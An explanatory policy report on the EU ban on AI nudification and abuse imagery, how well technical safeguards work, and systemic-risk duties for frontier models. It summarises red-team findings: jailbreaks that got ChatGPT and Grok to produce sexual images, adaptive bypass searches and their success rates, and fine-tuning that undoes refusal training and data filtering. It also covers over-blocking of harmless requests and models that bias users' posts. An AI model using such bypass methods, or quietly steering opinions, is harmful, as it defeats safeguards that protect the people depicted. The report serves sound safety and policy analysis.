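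In the simpler case, the system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material, and it is banned whatever safeguards it has. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If a provider advertises an app with before-and-after pictures of undressed women, those advertisements give the authorities most of the evidence they need to show that purpose.

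The ban also covers a system made for another purpose if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority has to establish all of these conditions. The provider needs no further safeguards against realistic nudes if the system cannot produce them, for example because its developers removed all nude pictures from the training data and tests confirm that this worked.

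Neither the article nor the recitals define "reproducible". Its ordinary meaning suggests that users can get the result again by the same method, which excludes a freak accident. But image generators involve chance, and the same request can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

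If 1% of attempts succeed, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a prohibited image. If one in a million succeeds, the chance is about 0.01%. A court would probably call the result reproducible only in the first case, but the Act does not specify how many attempts to allow. The number matters because an image costs almost nothing to generate, and a determined user can easily make 100 attempts in an evening.

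"Reasonably foreseeable" is easier to apply. Since the Grok events, no provider of a photo editor could plausibly claim that it did not expect users to try to undress people. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers unintended uses that may result from ordinary human behaviour, so forbidding nudes in the terms of use does not make them unforeseeable.

"Significant technical modification" is also undefined. Rewording a request is clearly not a technical modification, while spending days retraining a model on thousands of collected pictures is surely a significant one. Other cases fall in between. A user may delete the line of code that runs an open model's output filter, or download a small file of extra weights that somebody else has trained and load it with a click. These changes take little effort but greatly alter the model's behaviour. The original provider remains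 responsible for them if courts look at effort, but may not be if courts look at the technical effect.

The ban has no grace period for systems already on the market, unlike the marking duty. The amendment's transitional rule for high-risk systems expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected.

### What "reasonable and adequate" means

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. Recital 12 gives examples of possible measures, and no provider has to adopt all of them. Providers can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. When the system is running, they can check requests, filter outputs, restrict certain uses, look for patterns of abuse and let people report problems.

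According to the recital, measures should be reasonable "for the specific AI system". This allows for differences between, for example, a website where the provider can see every request and a program that runs on a user's computer. Measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of the prohibited output. Both conditions take account of known and foreseeable misuse, including circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

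The condition about demonstrable results means that installing the same filter as everyone else is not enough. Suppose all leading image generators use a filter that a well-known trick defeats a third of the time. A provider with this filter follows common practice but can hardly show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A provider with an outdated filter that performs well in tests may still fail the condition about the state of the art, although an authority would have little reason to pursue it.

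The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider should test its safeguards before release and keep the results, because it may have to produce them later. The recital does not specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. The phrase "in each specific case" does not help much, since it could refer to each system or to each attempt by a user. The first reading is more plausible, because a provider cannot demonstrate how its safeguards will perform against every future attempt.

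The article's "reliably prevent" sounds like a duty of result, while the recital's "sufficiently reduce" is typical of a duty of means. The recital's standard is more realistic, since every tested model sometimes fails, and courts may well adopt it. But only the article is binding, so a provider should be careful about relying fully on the recital. "Reliably" must at least mean that failures are rare.

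For some systems, no measure may be both reasonable and adequate. The only filter that works might cost more than a small provider earns, or also block most harmless pictures of people. Read literally, paragraph (1a) bans such a system. Recital 14 supports a milder reading, because it defends the ban as proportionate partly on the ground that providers of ordinary systems only have to implement "reasonable and adequate" measures. Even under the literal reading, a provider can usually solve the problem by offering less. It could stop accepting photographs of people or refuse all nudity. Recital 12 says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, but this does not give them a right to offer every capability to the public.

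The state of the art will also change, so a provider that complies in December 2026 may be out of date two years later. Providers also have to correct misuse that comes to light after release, for example when somebody publishes a request that reliably gets around a web service's filter. Recital 12 suggests that providers that keep control of their systems could follow up and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. It makes allowance for open-source releases, whose providers cannot change copies that users have already downloaded.

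The ban does not set a deadline for these corrections. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, criticises a similar gap in the EU's rules for platforms, which set no fixed deadline for removing such images. New rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Removing a picture is simpler than repairing a filter, so a fixed deadline might suit platforms better than providers.

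### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the prohibited material. Recital 12 confirms that the quality of the system's safeguards makes no difference. A magazine that bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make a nude of an actress is in breach. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected generator to make posters is not in breach, even if the generator produces a nude by accident.

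The ban does not cover private users, because they are not deployers. If a teenager uses an app to generate a nude image of a classmate, the app's provider may be in breach, but the teenager's responsibility depends on criminal law and on the classmate's rights under national law, which recital 16 leaves intact.

### Four systems under the ban

**A dedicated undressing app** is the easiest case because its name and advertising usually reveal its purpose. The provider might say that the app is only for pictures of consenting adults. That purpose would be lawful, but recital 12 would require a reliable way to collect and prove consent. If the app accepts any photograph from any user, the provider also has the problem that misuse is foreseeable and easy to reproduce.

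A small company that builds a general image-generation website on another laboratory's model is the provider of that system, so it must make sure the safeguards are adequate. It cannot assume that the laboratory's refusal training is enough. The risk is much higher if the site lets users upload photographs, because a model that works from text alone can generally depict only people who were in its training data, such as celebrities.

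The company would have to test the site with realistic attempts to misuse it, compare its safeguards with current practice and fix weaknesses that users report. If it does this and somebody still obtains a nude image of a politician after hours of trying, the company has a good argument that it complied. That argument is much weaker if the method used to get the image has been on a public forum for a month.

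The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, so publishing a system for free does not avoid the ban. But the ban refers to AI systems, not models. When a user retrains an openly released model, the original developer may therefore be outside the ban if it published only the weights, but probably isn't if it published them with a ready-to-run program. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases as a way of distributing systems but does not deal with weights published alone.

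If a developer releases a complete system with good safeguards and a user retrains it on pornography so that it undresses people in photographs, the retraining is probably a significant technical modification, in which case the developer is not responsible for the result. A user who then offers the modified system to others under their own name becomes a provider and is in breach because of the system's intended purpose. A user who keeps it for private use is neither a provider nor a deployer. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

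Recital 12 mentions medical tools and tools for trying on clothes. A program that shows a customer in a new coat exposes no intimate parts, so its output is outside the ban. A shop that sells underwear could show more of the customer's body if the customer gives explicit consent. In either case, the provider has to consider what happens when a user uploads someone else's photograph, because software that can replace clothes may also be able to remove them.

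A hospital can use AI to simulate the result of breast surgery if the patient explicitly consents. It can also improve the contrast of a mammogram, probably without consent, since paragraph (1b) exempts edits that reveal nothing more than the original image. An unconscious patient cannot consent. Recital 12 states that in an emergency doctors may exceptionally use a system to make intimate images for diagnosis or treatment, if they follow medical and data protection law, but the article contains no such exception and a recital cannot create one. A court would probably still protect the doctor, perhaps by interpreting the article in light of the patient's right to life, but the legislators could have avoided the problem by adding the exception to paragraph (1b).

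### Fines and first steps in enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. The amendment extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, the next size up, for most breaches of the AI Act but, as Jarovsky points out, not for breaches of this ban. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million therefore faces a maximum of €3.5 million, while a small mid-cap with €60 million faces a maximum of €35 million, more than half its turnover. The actual fine has to be proportionate.

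Where the AI Office is in charge, it can demand access to a system, inspect the provider's offices and order changes. It must tell the provider its preliminary findings before deciding whether there was a breach. A provider can offer commitments, such as a new filter, and if the Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends. If a provider ignores a decision, the Office can impose a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or worldwide turnover. The same conduct may also be a crime, and recital 15 requires member states to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same thing.

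Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). National authorities will handle most independent undressing apps. However, 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

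Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online on the ban's first day, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU still visit these sites. Outsiders cannot verify each site's safeguards, so its availability does not prove a breach, but sites of this kind would find it hard to claim another purpose.

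Many such sites are small and operate from outside the EU, which makes fines difficult to collect. Others, called "gateway" sites, do not run an AI system but place a link to an undressing app next to a person's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of those names on gateway sites. The operator of a gateway site is not the provider of the app, so the ban does not obviously apply to the operator. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these sites and to give app stores, payment companies and web hosts their own duties.

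On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask some of these intermediaries (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) whether undressing apps were available or spreading through their services and what they were doing about it. Cutting off access through intermediaries may affect an anonymous foreign site more than a fine it never pays.

On 2 December, the Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will supplement its existing ones on prohibited practices. Providers therefore have to comply before the Commission has settled its interpretation of the ban.

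## What technical safeguards do and how reliably they work

Recital 12 of the European Union's amendment gives examples of safeguards that could satisfy the ban on intimate images and abuse material: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and notice and action. Large providers combine several of these because each lets some unwanted material through.

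Data cleaning and refusal training change the model itself. The other measures operate outside it, usually on the provider's servers, and offer no protection once somebody runs the model elsewhere.

### Cleaning the training data

An image model learns to depict what its training pictures show, so developers can try to remove unwanted pictures before training begins. To find known child abuse images, they use hash matching, in which software converts each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, recommends lists from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, and a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Hash matching cannot recognise a picture that nobody has reported, so for new pictures developers need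 classifiers, which estimate what a picture shows and are sometimes wrong.

Removing abuse images from a model's training data is not enough, because the model can combine things it has learned separately. If the data contain ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, it may be able to produce abuse images without ever having seen one. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the broader approach of removing every picture of a child. They compared more than 20 automated detection methods. The best found 94% of the children, but it would still miss millions in a dataset of billions of pictures.

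They then trained models from scratch with and without this filtering. For ethical and legal reasons, they tested the models with a harmless substitute for abuse images, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made these pictures harder to obtain, but a user could still get one with high probability in at most 12 prompts. The children generated by models trained on filtered data also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The number of prompts would probably differ for abuse images, but the experiment suggests that a model can learn a concept from the few examples a filter misses.

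Filtering also made the models worse at generating lawful pictures, such as playgrounds, or young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". An earlier model, whose developers had removed all pictures of people from the training data, could not generate people. That is effective, but few customers would want such a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, instead removed pictures that a classifier had rated as probably pornographic, but according to Creţu and colleagues the model could still generate sexually explicit images.

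Mistakes in data cleaning are also hard to correct. If a developer discovers after release that the filter missed something, the only thorough remedy is to retrain the model.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers show a model many unwanted requests and reward it for declining them. This changes the weights, so the model refuses wherever it runs, and the provider has no extra computing costs for each request. But the model may learn to react to alarming words instead of harmful purposes and refuse, for example, to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

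Refusals also depend partly on chance, as Angell and colleagues found when they repeated the same harmful requests thousands of times. The provider's priorities seem to matter at least as much. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several companies' models would argue for harmful causes, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the researchers did not try to trick it. Google presumably knows how to train refusals as well as its competitors do, so the difference probably reflects what Google chose to train against.

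A pure image model is harder to train in this way, because it turns whatever text it receives into a picture and has no natural way to refuse. Many providers therefore put a language model in front of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a September 2026 document about the safety testing of its image generator, describes a language model that checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses those that break them before they reach the image model.

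### Checking and rewriting prompts

Guardrails of this kind use relatively little computing power, since no picture is generated when a request is refused. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words or web addresses, which OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* suggests as an additional measure. A word list is fast and predictable, but it may block a doctor writing about abuse and miss a harmful request that uses other words. A language model can consider context, but it costs more to run and can make less predictable errors.

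If users can upload photographs, the system has to check the picture and the instruction together. "Make this see-through" is harmless for a curtain but not for a colleague's dress. OpenAI's system checks the two together for malicious edits.

The provider can also rewrite a request instead of refusing it. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared two image generators on a standard set of unsafe prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which often rewrites a prompt into a milder one, gave safe results 52% of the time. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which usually blocks a request or passes it through unchanged, did so 40% of the time. When Seedream's filters failed, its images were also generally worse. Rewriting therefore seems to limit the harm when safeguards fail, but users get an image they did not ask for and may not know why.

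Checking a prompt cannot establish whether the person in a photograph has consented. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 The Guardian found several chatbots that refused some requests to remove a woman's dress but removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits. The EU ban does not cover such pictures, because hair is not an intimate part. Still, the test suggests that these safeguards respond to nudity rather than to lack of consent, even though lack of consent is why the law treats nude images of real people differently from other nudes.

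### Filtering the finished output

An output filter checks the picture or text after the model has produced it and before the user sees it, so it can catch a forbidden picture that came from a harmless-looking request. But the provider has already used computing power to generate the picture, and the user has to wait for the check. A chatbot provider must either hold back the answer until it has been checked or check it while the model is still writing, when the user may already have seen part of it.

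The filter is usually a classifier that gives each output a score. The provider sets a threshold and blocks every output that scores above it. Engineers measure the filter's performance by its recall, the share of forbidden images that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged images that are forbidden.

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured both for several nudity detectors, using people's judgments as the reference. The table gives their results for images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

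| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a specialised open-source detector | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL2, a general model that can interpret images | 35% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with detailed written criteria | 67% | 70% |

InternVL2 found far more of the explicit images than NudeNet, but about two-thirds of the images it flagged were not explicit. Gemini matched NudeNet's precision and found nearly nine times as many of the explicit images, so a better classifier can catch more of them without a larger share of its flags being wrong. These images came from deliberate attempts to get past DALL·E 3's safeguards, which makes them much harder to judge than ordinary ones. The researchers also used the detectors to score experiments, and a provider might choose different thresholds in a product.

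### An illustrative calculation

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when few requests are harmful. As an illustration, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, seek banned content. Its filter catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of all other requests. The daily errors are

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100 \quad\text{banned requests let through,}$$

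$$9{,}990{,}000 \times 0.005 = 49{,}950 \quad\text{lawful requests blocked.}$$

The filter blocks 59,850 requests, and only about one in six of those were for banned content. Because lawful requests are 999 times as common as banned ones, even a small error rate on lawful requests produces more blocks than there are banned requests.

The provider can lower the threshold to catch more banned requests, but more lawful ones will then score above it. The size of the increase depends on how the two groups' scores overlap. The next table assumes that the scores of banned and lawful requests form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

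| Banned requests caught | Banned requests let through per day | Lawful requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | about 5,600 |
| 99% | 100 | 49,950 |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 350,000 |

Raising the share of banned requests that the filter stops from 95% to 99% blocks about 110 more lawful requests for each additional banned one stopped, and going from 99% to 99.9% blocks about 3,300. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the number of lawful requests blocked for each additional banned one usually rises in this way. A provider might accept blocking that many lawful requests to stop child abuse images, but not to stop insults.

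A second filter may help more than a lower threshold. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, only one banned request a day would get past both, while the number of lawful requests blocked would roughly double to just under 100,000. In practice, a banned request that gets past one filter is more likely than average to get past another, so the benefit is smaller.

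### Usage restrictions

A provider can also limit what people may do with a system, for example by refusing photographs of people, requiring a verified account or switching off editing features in some countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that platforms would restrict access to "certain prompts and to certain conduct". A technical restriction can be very reliable. If a service accepts no uploads, nobody can give it a photograph of a neighbour. But the restriction also removes the feature for the many people with harmless uses, such as brightening a holiday picture.

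Restrictions that rely on the user's word achieve very little. When the EU's ban on nudifier apps took effect, the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to the ten most popular undressing sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Eight of the sites removed clothing, and six produced a fully nude image for free. The only safeguard they found was a box where users confirm they have the necessary consent.

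### Abuse detection

Filters check requests one at a time, while abuse detection looks for patterns over time, such as an account that sends fifty variations of a refused request. The provider can then suspend the account. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse related to biological weapons, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach a stable code to each of their users, so that investigators can trace misuse to one person without cutting off everyone else.

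Suspending accounts makes the other safeguards more effective because it limits how many times a user can try to get past them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, closing the account after ten attempts instead of 100 cuts the user's overall chance from 63% to just under 10%. But some banned users open new accounts, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* acknowledges, and OpenAI has an investigations team that looks for them.

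This measure also intrudes on privacy the most, because the provider has to store conversations and sometimes let employees read them. Detection often comes too late to help the victim, because the user may have saved the picture before being suspended.

### Notice and action

Under notice and action, victims, users or researchers report a problem and the provider responds. For a chatbot or image generator, this usually means closing a gap in the safeguards, since the provider cannot retrieve a picture from the user's computer. The process works only if someone reads the reports and acts on them. Researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images told the BBC they alerted OpenAI in May 2026 and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the change. OpenAI took further action after the BBC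 contacted it.

Reporting a weakness to one AI company does not necessarily protect the others' systems. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security company Mindgard found in July that a prompt that had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards also worked on Grok. Once such a weakness is public, a competitor would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the same misuse of its own system.

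### How often image generators fail

OpenAI tested the complete set of safeguards in Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The product has two models, Sunburst and Flare. Users would have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, Images 2.0. For sexual content alone, the figures were 0.52% with Sunburst, 1.04% with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0.

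The apparent progress on sexual content is based on very few failures. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 193 sexual prompts in which Sunburst failed once, Flare twice and Images 2.0 four times. Even with one failure in 193, the true failure rate for prompts of this kind could be close to 3%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe images is statistically significant and that its automated labels may contain errors. Its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

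In the same test, Sunburst produced a safe picture for 88% of the hateful prompts, so the checks had to block only 12%. It produced a safe picture for only 10% of the sexual prompts, and the checks blocked 89%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on checks that run on OpenAI's servers.

People trying to bypass a safeguard can learn from each refusal, which a fixed list of test prompts does not reproduce. Kharlapenko and colleagues, at the company White Circle, used an automated search that adapted to each service. They tried each resulting prompt three times and counted it as successful if people judged at least one image to be explicit. For nudity, between 3.27% and 13.33% of the prompts in the final stage of the search succeeded, depending on the model. Press reports that put the bypass rates of leading image models at just under 3% to 13% are based on these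 results. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other kinds of content, but most of those figures are estimates that correct for the errors of an automated judge.

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hateful or dehumanising images | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
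| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These figures describe a persistent attacker with good tools, and ordinary users would succeed far less often. They are also not failure rates for the EU ban, which covers identifiable people, because the study counted any explicit image of a woman. For GPT-Image-2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, nudity was the best-protected category. This may be because providers have worked on nudity longest, but it is also easier to define. The people who labelled the images agreed moderately well about nudity and noticeably less about hate or violence, and such disagreement limits how consistent a filter trained on human judgments can be.

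When the researchers repeated older circumvention methods, some with reported success rates of around 30%, almost none still worked. Providers evidently fix known weaknesses, so a provider can get a reassuring result by testing only against older methods.

Government testers have found similar weaknesses in other systems. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, across a range of harmful requests, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. The British government says safeguards are improving but there is more to do.

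No test can prove that a system is secure against every prompt. Creţu and colleagues point out that a complete test of an image model would have to cover every possible text prompt and starting noise, and that the theory of these models is not advanced enough for a formal proof. In 2025 a group that included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones, roughly because a powerful model can decode a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot.

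### How often safeguards block lawful requests

Providers publish much less about over-blocking. When OpenAI (2025) tested image generation in GPT-4o, it measured both output that broke its policies and refusals of requests that it should have fulfilled. The card for Images 2.5, published eighteen months later, gives detailed figures on unsafe images but no rate of wrongful refusals. Its category of blocked unsafe images does not measure over-blocking, because every prompt in that test was meant to produce something forbidden.

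One of the few published rates comes from Anthropic and is for text. In early 2025 the company tested classifiers that mainly targeted questions about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automated circumvention attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation required by about 24%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 additional refusals, close to the illustrative example. But the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in Anthropic's sample, and filtering one narrow subject is easier than filtering everything a provider wants to exclude.

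The evidence on consumer products is mostly user complaints. After an update to Google's Gemini app in late August 2026, users reported that it refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected these reports and cited a tester who found that the same filters still missed explicit images. If that is right, Google accepted more false alarms without solving the original problem. But people who have a bad experience are more likely to post about it, and the site exists to document AI's disadvantages, so the reports cannot show how common the refusals were.

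Political debate can also easily overlook the harm over-blocking does to users. Markéta Gregorová, another member of the European Parliament who worked on the ban, argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that the cost to most providers would be minimal because they already had measures in place. This is plausible for the cost of installing a filter, but it leaves out the users whose legitimate requests would be refused under a stricter threshold. The ban gives providers a reason to choose a stricter threshold, since they can be fined for blocking too little but not for blocking too much.

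### When the developer publishes the weights

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the prompts or the pictures and cannot suspend the user. Prompt guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection therefore stay in place only if the developer includes them in the program and the user leaves them on. A report of misuse can lead to a safer next version, but the old one remains available.

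Refusal training and data cleaning still protect a model after someone downloads it because their effects are in the weights. Refusal training is the weaker safeguard, since further training can undo it without teaching the model anything new. Many open image models had little protection to begin with. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion and found that they produced sexual, violent and other harmful images in response to harmful prompts.

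Further training can reverse most of the effect of data cleaning, even though a user cannot simply switch on knowledge that the model never acquired. Creţu and colleagues found that, after a modest amount of further training on pictures of children, filtered models needed about as many prompts as unfiltered ones to produce a child wearing glasses, and the children looked only about two years older. Such training could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. The researchers conclude that this kind of filtering gives open-weight models no protection. That seems right for a determined offender, but filtering may still hinder people who only prompt a model and never modify it.

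They also propose a way to decide when a model is secure enough. Let $t_1$ be the time an attacker needs to modify the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ the number of images needed to succeed with a chosen probability. The developer sets a minimum time $t_{\max}$, for example 20 years, and requires

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \ge t_{\max}.$$

For a hosted service whose users cannot modify the model, $t_1$ is zero, so $Q$ has to be very large. If each image takes five seconds, an attacker can generate about 126 million in 20 years. Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 95% over that time would require a failure rate below about one in 42 million per image. No published test of an image generator has shown a rate close to that low, but a hosted service can make up some of the difference by suspending the attacker long before 20 years have passed.

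The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on filters and account suspensions. Its best hope is to make modifying the model take about as much effort as training a new one, but modification is currently quick and cheap. Until that changes, a developer that wants to rely on those safeguards has to keep the weights on its own servers.

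## Systemic risk: the duties on the most capable general-purpose models

The laws described so far require providers to prevent particular content, such as a nude image of a real person. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act uses a broader test, systemic risk, which concerns the large-scale harm a model could make possible. Providers must assess and reduce this risk, but the Act does not list answers that their models must refuse to give. A provider can therefore comply even if its chatbot occasionally gives a dangerous answer, and can be in breach before that happens, for example by skipping the required tests.

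### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products.

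Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the best general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve. On a literal reading, a model that could help somebody build a weapon would no longer meet it once competitors had overtaken the model, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before.

The word "specific" also narrows the definition. Small, old image generators can produce CSAM, so this risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced models. The risk that a chatbot will guide a beginner through making a pathogen fits the definition much better, because weaker models are less likely to be able to give that guidance.

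Recital 110 describes systemic risk more broadly. Its examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Parliament had wanted a separate duty on illegal content, but the final Act instead includes such content as an example in this recital. A single libellous answer would hardly be a systemic risk, but a model that gave millions of voters the wrong election date might well be one.

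### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. Engineers estimate the training computation $C$ of a language model from its number of weights $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ in its training data:

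$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion weights, it takes about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, so the presumption applies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

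A provider can calculate this number before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But the number measures the computation used in training rather than the model's ability, so as training methods improve, a new model below the threshold can outperform an old one above it. The Commission can designate such a model individually if it becomes aware of the model, and can also change the threshold.

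### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

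These are duties of means. The article does not specify which risks to test for, how much mitigation is enough or when a provider must keep a model off the market. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the fourth and final version, grouped under transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

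Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. For the model, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

### Identifying the risks

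Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance to its model:

| Risk | What the Code covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more destructive |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
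| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The signatory must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", including CSAM and intimate images made without consent. The signatory then decides for itself which of these risks are systemic. If it concludes that hateful content is not a systemic risk of its model, the rest of the process does not apply to that content.

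Some harms appear only across many outputs. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

The researchers then modelled a network in which an AI system edits every post. In the simplest version, everyone starts with the same opinion $x_0$, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People give their original opinion a weight of $\lambda$ and other people's posts the remaining weight. The AI system moves each post a fraction $1-m$ of the way towards a fixed position $\nu$. One edit therefore shifts the opinion in a post by $(1-m)(\nu-x_0)$. Once opinions have settled, the total shift is that amount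 multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)m}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. An edit that moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53 would eventually move everyone's opinion to about 0.59. If people are more stubborn, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the multiplier falls slightly below one, so the network no longer amplifies the bias.

None of these edits would be considered unsafe on its own, but their accumulated effect could be a systemic risk. That effect does not fit the Code's category of harmful manipulation well, because the category requires "strategic distortion" and the provider may not have intended the bias or even known about it. It would be on the list only if the provider chose to add it as a risk to democratic processes. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that existing EU legislation may be insufficient for risks of this kind.

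### A request for dangerous biological information

Under the Code, the provider of a new chatbot has to prepare, months in advance, for the possibility that a person with some laboratory training will ask it how to produce a dangerous pathogen and come back for help whenever a step fails.

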